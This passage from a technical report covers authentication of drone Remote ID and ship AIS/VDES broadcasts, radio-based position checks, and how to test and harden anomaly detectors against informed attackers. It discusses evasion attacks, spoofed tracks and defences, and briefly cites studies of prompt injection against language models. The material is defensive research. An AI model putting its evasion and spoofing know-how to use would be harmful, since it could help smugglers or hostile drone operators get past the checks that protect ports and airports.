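Anyone who has K₅ can therefore compute K₄ but not K₆. The phone registers K₀ with a trusted server. In second i of the flight, the drone broadcasts its message, a short tag computed from the message and the secret key Kᵢ, and the previous key Kᵢ₋₁, so it reveals Kᵢ one second later. The receiver can then recompute the tag and check that applying F to Kᵢ i times gives the registered K₀. Once Kᵢ is public, anyone can forge a tag with it, so the receiver must also confirm that the message arrived before the drone revealed the key.

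This took about 10 milliseconds per message, compared with 1.2 seconds for a digital signature. The drone broadcasts every second, so hardware that needs 1.2 seconds to sign a message could not keep up. The authentication data also took up half as much space.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated drones that used Remote ID to avoid collisions. Without authentication, five invented drones made all four change course. With authentication, the four ignored ten invented drones because the attacker could not register a key. The simulation had no real radio channel and assumed a trustworthy server and correctly working GPS. It tested only whether outsiders could deceive drones. A dishonest pilot trying to deceive an airport could register properly and then broadcast a false position with valid tags.

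A pilot can also switch Remote ID off. If a radar or microphone then detects the drone, the missing broadcast is itself a reason to investigate, though a drone with a broken transmitter would look the same.

### Where did the signal come from?

A receiver can check a reported position without trusting the message, because the radio signal itself holds evidence of where it came from.

The simplest evidence of a transmitter's position is the direction its signal arrives from, which an antenna array can measure. Bearings from two stations cross at the transmitter. At a distance of 40 kilometres, an error of 2 degrees puts the bearing line about 1.4 kilometres off, so this method can expose a false position in another bay but not a small displacement.

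Arrival times can be more precise. If a signal reaches two stations at times t₁ and t₂, then

d₁ − d₂ = c × (t₁ − t₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the transmitter and c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. A ship 30 kilometres from one station and 36 kilometres from the other produces a difference of 20 microseconds. One such difference places the ship somewhere on a curve, and a third station normally narrows this to a point. The stations need closely synchronised clocks. A single AIS bit lasts about 104 microseconds, in which the signal travels 31 kilometres, so they have to time its arrival to a small fraction of a bit.

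Doppler shift is the change in frequency caused by movement towards or away from the receiver. It is approximately f × v / c, where f is the transmitted frequency, v is the speed of approach and c is the speed of light. At AIS frequencies, a ship moving at 10 metres per second shifts the signal by only about 5 hertz. A transmitter frequency error of one part in a million would shift it by 162 hertz, so a shore station can learn little from Doppler shift. A satellite moving at 7.5 kilometres per second produces shifts of up to about 4,000 hertz, which change as it passes overhead in a pattern that depends on the ship's position.

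Received power also depends on distance, but a weak signal may come from a distant transmitter or a low-powered one. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) addresses this problem for drones. One solution is to compare the power measured at two receivers. In open air, a drone 100 metres from one receiver and 200 metres from the other should deliver four times as much power to the nearer one, whatever the transmitter's strength. Buildings and the angle of the drone's antenna can change this ratio.

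Where coverage is good enough, these methods can expose false positions in all four of the earlier cases, including the two that signatures miss. They cannot show whether a crew lied or received false GPS signals, but comparison with nearby ships helps with that. They also fail for virtual buoys, because the mariner does not normally know where the genuine transmitter is.

Coverage is the main limit on timing, which usually requires three stations within range of the ship at once. Raymaker and colleagues note that Crowd-GPS-Sec, a system that detects false GPS signals from crowdsourced aircraft data, needs a dense network of receivers that does not exist at sea. Satellites are the only remaining option on the open ocean.

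A receiver can also try to recognise a transmitter by the small flaws in its electronics. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* distinguishes two tests that a shore station would need. The first checks whether the transmitter belongs to any known ship, which can expose an outsider. The second checks whether it belongs to the ship named in the message, which is needed when one known ship copies another's identity. Neither test exposes a ship that uses its own transmitter to report a false position. The approach also assumes that an attacker cannot control the flaws in the transmitted signal. Ma and colleagues' digital attack on a fingerprinting system is a reason to test that assumption over the air.

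### Finding room for the signatures

A standard signature is 512 bits long, three times the length of the position report it protects. The lighthouse engineers first sent signatures over the AIS channels, but the extra traffic made this practical for only a small share of messages, so they moved the signatures to VDES.

*A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* calculates what percentage of the theoretical capacity authentication would use for a shore station that broadcasts GPS corrections every two seconds. VDES divides each minute into 2,250 time slots per channel.

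| VDES channel width | Digital signatures, slots per minute | TESLA, slots per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kHz | 90 (1.0%) | 36 (0.4%) |
| 100 kHz | 30 (1.3%) | 36 (1.6%) |

Each signature needs three slots on the narrow channel, and the channel-sharing rules would require the station to reserve 375 slots a minute to use 90. TESLA avoids this, but it saves no slots on the wide channel, where a signature fits into one slot.

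Signing the position reports of every ship would be much harder. The two main AIS channels have room for 4,500 single-slot messages a minute, twice the number of slots on one wide VDES channel. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* nevertheless cites earlier work that found enough capacity to sign all AIS messages. The capacity could be enough if ships put several signatures in each slot. At the fastest setting, a slot has room for about nine, but a ship that waited to send nine together would delay verification.

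*A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* proposes that ships sign every message in quiet waters. In congested areas, a shore station could switch to a mode in which it authenticates its own broadcasts with TESLA and ships send most of their messages unsigned. The station could order a particular ship to sign its next message, or publish a list of recent messages that it believes to be genuine or false, though the list's accuracy would depend on the station's independent checks. This mode saves capacity, but it would leave most ship reports unsigned near large harbours, where a false track may be most useful to a smuggler.

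Protecting signatures against quantum computers would add to the load. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge today's signatures, and ships keep their equipment for decades. The smallest quantum-safe signature the study considers is 5,328 bits, about ten times the present length, and would nearly fill the largest VDES slot. TESLA would then be more attractive, because one long signature can protect a whole series of messages.

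### Keys and old equipment

When someone steals a private key, the authority has to revoke it and tell every receiver. Ships often have poor internet connections, so a stolen key could keep working at sea for some time after it is revoked. The system also has to cover ships under many flags, whose authorities follow different procedures. The lighthouse trial used the Maritime Identity Registry, a decentralised scheme for issuing and checking maritime keys, but it had only one sender, so it did not test how well the scheme would work for the world's fleet.

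TESLA needs less capacity but depends on accurate time. Ships usually get the time from satellites, so an attacker who can falsify the satellite signal may be able to make a receiver accept a message authenticated with a key that is already public.

Any new system must also work alongside the AIS sets already on board. If the signature is sent separately, an old receiver can still read the ordinary message and ignore the signature. But the old receiver gains no protection, as the test ship's own displays showed. A shore authority could benefit sooner by upgrading its receivers, though only for messages from ships that sign them.

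### Rules and standards in 2026

The standards now provide for authentication, but they leave ships and drones free to operate without it.

| System | Document | Status | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDES | ITU technical recommendation | New edition, February 2026 | Equipment should be able to verify signatures |
| VDES | IALA guideline G1192 | Dated June 2025 | Guidance on how to authenticate messages |
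| AIS and VDES | IMO amendments | Adopted May 2026, expected in force January 2028 | Ships may use VDES instead of AIS |
| Remote ID | FAA rule | In force | Not required |
| Remote ID | ASTM F3411-22a | Published standard | Optional |

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set out the ability to verify signatures in *Technical characteristics for VHF data exchange system in the maritime mobile service* (2026). This recommendation covers what equipment can do and doesn't oblige ships to sign anything. The guideline comes from IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation.

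The IMO's decision has the most legal weight. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes VDES as an alternative to the AIS that ships must now carry, and *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by the ship classification society DNV, confirms that carrying VDES is voluntary. A crew that plans to falsify its ship's identity can therefore keep its old AIS set after 2028.

Adoption will probably begin with messages from shore. The lighthouse engineers report that IALA's guideline, then awaiting approval, treated virtual buoys as a primary use for authentication. Mariners cannot check a virtual buoy by eye or radar, and a few public authorities can sign the messages for all of them. Anomaly detectors, however, analyse position reports from ships with thousands of separate owners, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to adopt authentication voluntarily.

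## How should a detector be tested and hardened against an informed attacker?

The tester should act as an attacker who knows both the detector and its defences, and make only changes that someone could make in the real world. The detector should be set to a false-alarm rate chosen beforehand, and the tester should count how many attacks succeed at that rate. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete test of this kind for a drone detector or a ship-tracking detector. Most of the evidence on defences comes from related systems, such as modulation classifiers and sound classifiers.

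### State what the attacker can know and change

A test needs a written description of the attacker: what they know about the detector, which of its responses they can see, and what they can alter. Without this description, people can mistake resistance to one attack for resistance to many. For example, a manufacturer might advertise an acoustic detector as "resistant to acoustic attack" after it withstands sounds from a loudspeaker outside the fence. An airport worried about a modified drone would learn nothing from that claim, because the testers never modified the drone.

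The description should state that the attacker knows the defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of language models that look up documents, cites the standard view that a test using only attacks older than the defence establishes nothing. This is slightly too harsh, since failing such a test shows that a defence is bad. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns Google's language models, accepts older attacks as a baseline but warns that they often miss what a resourceful opponent could do. The principle of testing against an informed attacker applies equally to microphones and AIS, but the success rates measured on language models can't be carried over.

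### Keep the changes physically possible

Restricting a test to physically possible ship movements prevents it from exaggerating the danger of evasion. Suppose a researcher edits one AIS record so that a ship appears to move 20 kilometres sideways in ten seconds. A model of normal routes misses the change, and the researcher counts a successful evasion. But the jump implies a speed of 7,200 kilometres per hour, which even the simplest speed check would catch.

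Limiting the size of each change to a drone's data doesn't ensure that the altered data is physically possible. In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues attacked onboard software that looks for false data in a drone's flight and network records. Each record had 65 measurements, including position, velocity and the length of wireless messages. The attacks could change each measurement only slightly, but their formulas didn't require the altered position to be consistent with the altered velocity. Some of the altered records may therefore describe flights that no drone could make.

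A size limit can also exclude changes that are easy in practice. A ship can broadcast a smooth track 50 kilometres from its true one as easily as a track 50 metres away. The permitted changes should therefore depend on what the drone, ship or transmitter can do, even if this complicates the mathematics.

### Fix the false-alarm rate

The tester should set the threshold on harmless recordings, keep it fixed during the attack and report the false-alarm rate beside every detection rate. Reifschneider set his limits for boats this way. If radio detector A finds 90% of drones under attack and detector B finds 70%, but A raises false alarms on 8% of harmless recordings and B on 1%, A may find more drones just because its threshold is lower. Comparing them with both set to a 1% false-alarm rate would show which one resists the attack better.

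The results from Aboelmagd and colleagues show why this matters. They compared transfer attacks, designed on a substitute model trained on different data, with query attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tests the real detector and adjusts the input according to its response. These are the detection rates under the strongest attack of each kind, with false-alarm rates in brackets:

| Neural network | No evasion | Strongest transfer attack | Strongest query attack |
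|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 99.4% (0.3%) | 76.7% (13.2%) | 47.5% (0.7%) |
| Convolutional | 99.7% (9.9%) | 54.2% (26.5%) | 43.2% (0.2%) |
| Recurrent | 99.6% (0%) | 34.8% (0%) | 32.0% (0%) |

The results only partly support Aboelmagd and colleagues' conclusion that query attacks consistently do more damage than transfer attacks. The strongest query attack does, but the feedforward network detected 89.8% of cases under another one, more than under either type of transfer attack. The convolutional network's detection rates are hard to compare because its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.2% to 39.5% across the attacks, even though an attack on malicious records shouldn't change how a fixed detector treats harmless ones. For the recurrent network, which had no false alarms under either of the two attacks compared, the query attack's advantage was only 2.8 percentage points.

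Drones that the detector misses even without an attack should also be counted separately. If it misses 30 of 100 drones without an attack, and the same 30 plus 15 more with one, the attack hid 15 of the 70 drones it would otherwise have detected, or 21%. Reporting 45% would count the detector's ordinary misses as successes for the attack.

### Use random noise as a control

Testing a detector with random noise of the same power as the attack shows how much of the attack's effect comes from power alone. Suppose an acoustic detector finds 95% of drones in quiet conditions, 93% with random noise and 40% with a designed sound of equal power. Almost all of the loss then comes from the design. If random noise had lowered detection to 45%, the design would have added little, and the detector's main problem would be ordinary noise.

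The noise should match the designed signal in power and in how that power is spread across frequencies. It is only a control and can't replace the attack, because it isn't the result of a search for the worst change.

### Separate the training data from the test data

Recordings from one session share the same microphone, weather and background. If a developer splits them between the training and test sets, the detector can score well by recognising the session. Similarly, if every drone recording comes from one microphone and every harmless recording from another, the detector may learn the hiss of the microphone instead of the sound of the drone. An attack tested on such a detector might disturb only the microphone's hiss.

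Ship data have the same problem because ships repeat their routes. *Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) measured its effect on models that predict a ship's course, using a month of AIS data from Danish waters and another from the U.S. Gulf coast. When the same ships appeared in the training and test data, the one-hour prediction error of TrAISformer, a large model, was 23–25% lower than when they did not. A compact model's error was at most 2% lower. A further test on the Danish data traced the large model's improvement to the test ships' own past tracks in the training data.

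Testing in new waters caused a much bigger failure. On the U.S. data, TrAISformer's one-hour error rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres when the test area lay outside the training area. It represents longitude as a set of numbered bins, and 99.9% of the test cases fell in bins absent from its training data. The compact model, which uses positions relative to the ship, had a smaller increase in error, from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres. An anomaly detector built on TrAISformer would raise false alarms almost everywhere in a new area.

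The way researchers score predictions can also mislead. TrAISformer's published results came from making 16 predictions for each track and counting only the one closest to the ship's true course. Scoring this way lowered the error by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 compared with a single prediction, according to Raisi and Nazarzehi Had. A working detector has no true course to compare against, so it can't choose the best of 16. If it accepted any report close to one of them, a false track would have 16 chances to pass as normal.

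### Attack the whole system, including its defence

The tester has to measure the whole system's alarms, because the system can miss a drone more or less often than its classifier does. Suppose an acoustic system filters the sound, classifies each second and raises an alarm if it detects a drone in at least three of five seconds. An attack on the classifier alone hides the drone in 60% of the seconds. If the misses were independent, the system would miss the drone in about 68% of five-second periods, but it would have a 99% chance of raising at least one alarm over a minute, or 12 such periods.

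Designing the attack without considering the defence is a more dangerous mistake. The filter may then seem effective only because the attack wasn't designed to get past it. An informed attacker would account for both the filter and the three-of-five rule when searching for an attack, so the tester should too.

Transfer results understate the danger for a similar reason. An attacker with the full model can use every signal available to an attacker with a substitute, and can also search for better ones. The radio attack by Gazit and colleagues, for example, did far more damage with the full model. A detector that survives a transfer attack may still fail against other attackers, including one with the full model.

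The tester can also check whether the attack itself works. If the white-box attack does worse than a transfer attack on the same recordings, the tester's search is probably faulty. The tester can also increase the permitted change until the detector ought to fail. If a huge change still has no effect, an error in the test is more likely than a perfect detector.

### Run enough independent trials

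Suppose the attack fails in all 300 trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The attack could therefore still succeed about 1% of the time. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials, no successes | Highest success rate at 95% confidence |
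|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An evasion rate of 1% may be acceptable for a single flight but not against a determined smuggler. In 50 independent attempts, the smuggler would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of evading the detector at least once.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred clips from ten flights cover only ten sets of conditions. If the attack would succeed on either all of a flight's clips or none of them, the test has only ten independent trials, and the true success rate could be as high as 26%. The figure also applies only to the attack tested, since a better one could succeed more often.

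False alarms need the same calculation. No false alarms in 300 independent harmless clips would still allow a rate of 1%.

### Confirm the result in the field

A radio attack that succeeds in 95% of digital trials might succeed in only 20% of flights because the drone turns and its signal fades. Field trials measure the in-flight success rate directly, so testers need not infer it from laboratory results. They can also show that the detector performs worse than expected even without an attack. Neither Gazit and colleagues nor Reifschneider reports any field trials.

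The tester should switch the attack on and off in random order, so that a change in wind or radio traffic doesn't look like an effect of the attack. Outdoor trials are expensive and often need a transmission licence, so it makes sense to do the digital work first and test outdoors only the attacks that worked in the earlier steps.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a detector with the most harmful examples the developer can find. The aim is to choose the model's parameters, θ, to solve

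minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training signal, y is its correct label, and f is the model. The loss L is higher when the model's answer is worse. Δ is the set of permitted changes, and δ is one of them. The inner part finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that loss. If a drone recording has a loss of 0.2 unaltered and 1.5 after the worst permitted change, training adjusts the model to lower the 1.5.

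Developers usually can't find the exact maximum, so they approximate it with a known attack. Many also train on unaltered signals. In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave attacked and unaltered signals equal weight when they trained a modulation classifier.

The defence therefore suits the attack used in training, and an adaptive attacker can look for a change outside Δ or one that the approximate search missed. Liu and colleagues trained their 24-class radio classifier against one standard iterative attack, then tested it with attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. At the strongest settings of two such attacks, its accuracy fell to 30.2% and 32.1%.

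Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary signals. Liu and colleagues report that their denoiser's 70.0% accuracy was a relative improvement of 10.2% over adversarial training, which implies that adversarial training scored about 63.5%. The original classifier scored 80.4% on signals given their gentlest cleaning and presumably did better without it, so adversarial training probably lowered accuracy by at least 17 percentage points. A drone detector might lose less because it has fewer categories to confuse, but nobody appears to have measured this.

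For ships, the hard part would be defining Δ, which would have to cover every false track a crew could plausibly broadcast, including smooth ones far from the ship's real track.

### Input filtering

A filter removes parts of the signal where the developer expects little useful information. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues designed one to counter two common attacks on modulation classifiers. The original signals had most of their energy at low frequencies, while the attacks' energy was spread more widely, so blocking high frequencies should remove more of the attack than of the signal. A classifier trained on filtered signals was on average 20% more accurate under these attacks than an ordinary one.

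The filter was only modestly selective. For ten of the eleven kinds of modulation, it removed on average about a quarter of the signal's power and a little over 40% of the attack's. For the eleventh, a form of voice radio called single sideband, it removed about 90% of the signal's power and only half of the attack's. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suspect that the filter's symmetrical design caused this. A drone's video link fills a wide band, so a similar filter might remove a lot of its signal too.

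An adaptive attacker can in principle defeat such a filter by putting the attack where the signal is, because the filter then cannot block the attack without also blocking the signal.

Learned filters, such as Liu and colleagues' denoiser, do not depend on one fixed range of frequencies. With the denoiser, the classifier was 60.1% and 61.3% accurate under the two attacks that cut accuracy to about 30% with adversarial training. These scores probably overstate the denoiser's robustness, because both attacks seek the smallest possible change and so leave the signal just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where almost any cleaning can move it back. The denoiser did much worse under the iterative attacks described earlier, which push the signal further past the boundary.

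The best amount of cleaning also varied with the attack. Liu and colleagues found that the gentlest setting worked best against attacks that make the smallest changes, while the standard iterative attack required more cleaning as its strength increased. The defender has to choose a setting before knowing which attack will come, and an adaptive attacker would learn that setting and search for a signal that remains harmful after cleaning.

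### Randomised smoothing

The defences above may fail against a new attack, whereas randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The detector adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label that f(x + noise) returns most often

If a share p of the noisy copies would receive that label, no added change with a total size below R can alter the answer:

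R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If p is 97.7%, R is 2σ. The detector can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, so it uses a lower limit on p, calculated like the limit for 300 trials. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to spoken words and environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. The table gives results for the smallest and largest amounts of noise they tried. "Certified" means the answer was correct and came with a guarantee, however small.

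| Sounds | σ | Certified | Median guaranteed change, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.008 |
| Spoken words | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.064 |
| Environmental | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.008 |
| Environmental | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.064 |

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. Even at the higher noise level, the typical spoken clip had about 4 million times the power of the largest change covered. The guarantee would not have covered any of the attacks on everyday sounds that Alexandropoulos tested, in which the original sound had only 3 to 100 times the power of the change.

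This is partly because the experiment used low noise levels. In every row, R for the median clip was about 3.2σ, the value 10,000 unanimous copies would give, so the classifiers could probably have tolerated more noise, with larger guarantees. But accuracy on environmental sounds was already falling, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues note that for radio too, more noise increases R but makes the classifier less useful. Radio signals also arrive with noise in them. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) points out that smoothing only slightly raises the existing level, whereas the images used in computer vision start out clean.

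The guarantee covers changes to the sound if the detector adds noise to the waveform, but only changes to the spectrogram if it adds noise there. There is no simple way to convert one guarantee into the other. On environmental sounds, spectrogram smoothing certified 68.4% of clips at σ = 0.02 and waveform smoothing 65.5%, but the higher figure doesn't mean that spectrogram smoothing protects better against an attacker using a loudspeaker.

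Small processing steps can also affect the guarantee. When Park, Chaudhari and colleagues cut off the waveform's peaks after adding the noise, the share of certified spoken clips fell from 92.3% to 80.1%, and the total change to the waveform was about 270 times the size of the added noise. The guarantee still held, but it applied to the classifier and the cutting step together. A vendor should therefore state which signal the guarantee covers and how that signal is processed before classification.

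The guarantee doesn't apply if an attacker makes a change larger than R, or one that the calculation doesn't describe as a small addition. For example, a guarantee that covers position changes of up to 200 metres gives no protection against a ship that reports a smooth track 50 kilometres away. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply a secure model. Certification also takes a lot of computation. A detector that certified every second of sound with 10,000 copies would have to classify 10,000 clips a second.

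### Attack detection

A system can also look for signs of tampering and refuse to trust a suspicious input. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, combined this idea with adversarial training. Their network has one output for the type of radio modulation and another that indicates whether the signal is under attack. Training minimises

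total loss = 0.1 × classification loss + 0.9 × attack-detection loss

Each part includes both original and attacked signals. The larger weight makes the network concentrate on recognising attacks.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues built the defence for small added perturbations. Unlike many studies, they gave the attacker full access and aimed the attacks at both outputs. An attack succeeded only if the signal received the wrong label and also passed as unaltered. With the attack as powerful as the background noise and a tenth as powerful as the radio signal, the standard iterative attack succeeded on 32% of signals, compared with almost 100% for the four comparison systems. A simpler one-step attack succeeded on almost none, compared with 58–73% for the other systems.

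This is the best recent evidence from radio that a defence can help against an attacker who knows about it. However, the test was digital, used 1,000 modulation signals and did not involve drones. The attack gave equal weight to fooling the two outputs. A different balance or a longer search might succeed more often, so the 32% success rate is a minimum for an attacker with full knowledge.

The defence's false-alarm rate on ordinary signals is also unclear. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues report the share of attacks missed and an overall accuracy that combines attacked and ordinary signals, but neither figure gives that rate. An operator would need to know it, because a busy airport may prefer a weaker defence to one that regularly rejects genuine signals. The network with the indicator took as long to process 1,000 signals as a network without it.

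None of these defences can supply information that the sensor didn't receive. For this reason, Walter and colleagues argue for resilience beyond the individual model. Independent measurements remain valuable even with the best-trained classifier.

### What should researchers publish?

The case for openness is that outsiders have to be able to attack a defence before anyone can trust it. PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label fits its movement, seemed highly reliable until other researchers designed an attack against it. If its developers had kept the method secret, buyers might still trust it. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when an attacker can buy the product and experiment with it.

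The argument for restricting publication is that attackers can use published work immediately, while airports and ports may take years to replace equipment. Using a finished attack signal also takes much less skill than designing one. The results from Gazit and colleagues support keeping trained models private but give little reason to hide their architecture.

Reifschneider released his test software, settings and summary results but withheld the trained camera models, the fitted models of vessel movement and high-quality patch designs. He acknowledged that his results on speed and warning time could also help attackers, but pointed out that attackers already use physical disguise. Other researchers can check his method, though they would have to train their own models to repeat the patch attacks.

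A similar division would work for most drone and ship detectors:

| Publish | Share only with operators and trusted testers |
|---|---|
| The attacker's assumed knowledge and abilities | Trained models from working systems |
| The type of detector and defence | Exact thresholds at particular sites |
| Numbers of trials, sessions, devices and ships | Attack signals or false tracks that are ready to use |
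| Detection and false-alarm rates, with and without attack | Gaps in sensor coverage and observation schedules |
| Software for splitting the data and scoring results | Details that would let someone repeat an attack on a named site |

Readers can use the left-hand column to judge whether a test was fair, but not to repeat the strongest attack. An independent laboratory should therefore have access to both columns and publish its success rates, including failures. This works only if the laboratory is competent and free of the manufacturer's control, so a buyer should check both.

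Researchers who find a serious weakness should normally tell the manufacturer first and agree on a date for publication. Software companies use the delay to write a fix, but a learned detector may have no quick fix. Operators still need to know about the weakness, because they can add a sensor or a patrol while they wait. Researchers can warn them by publishing the failure rate and the test conditions, but not the signal that caused the failure.
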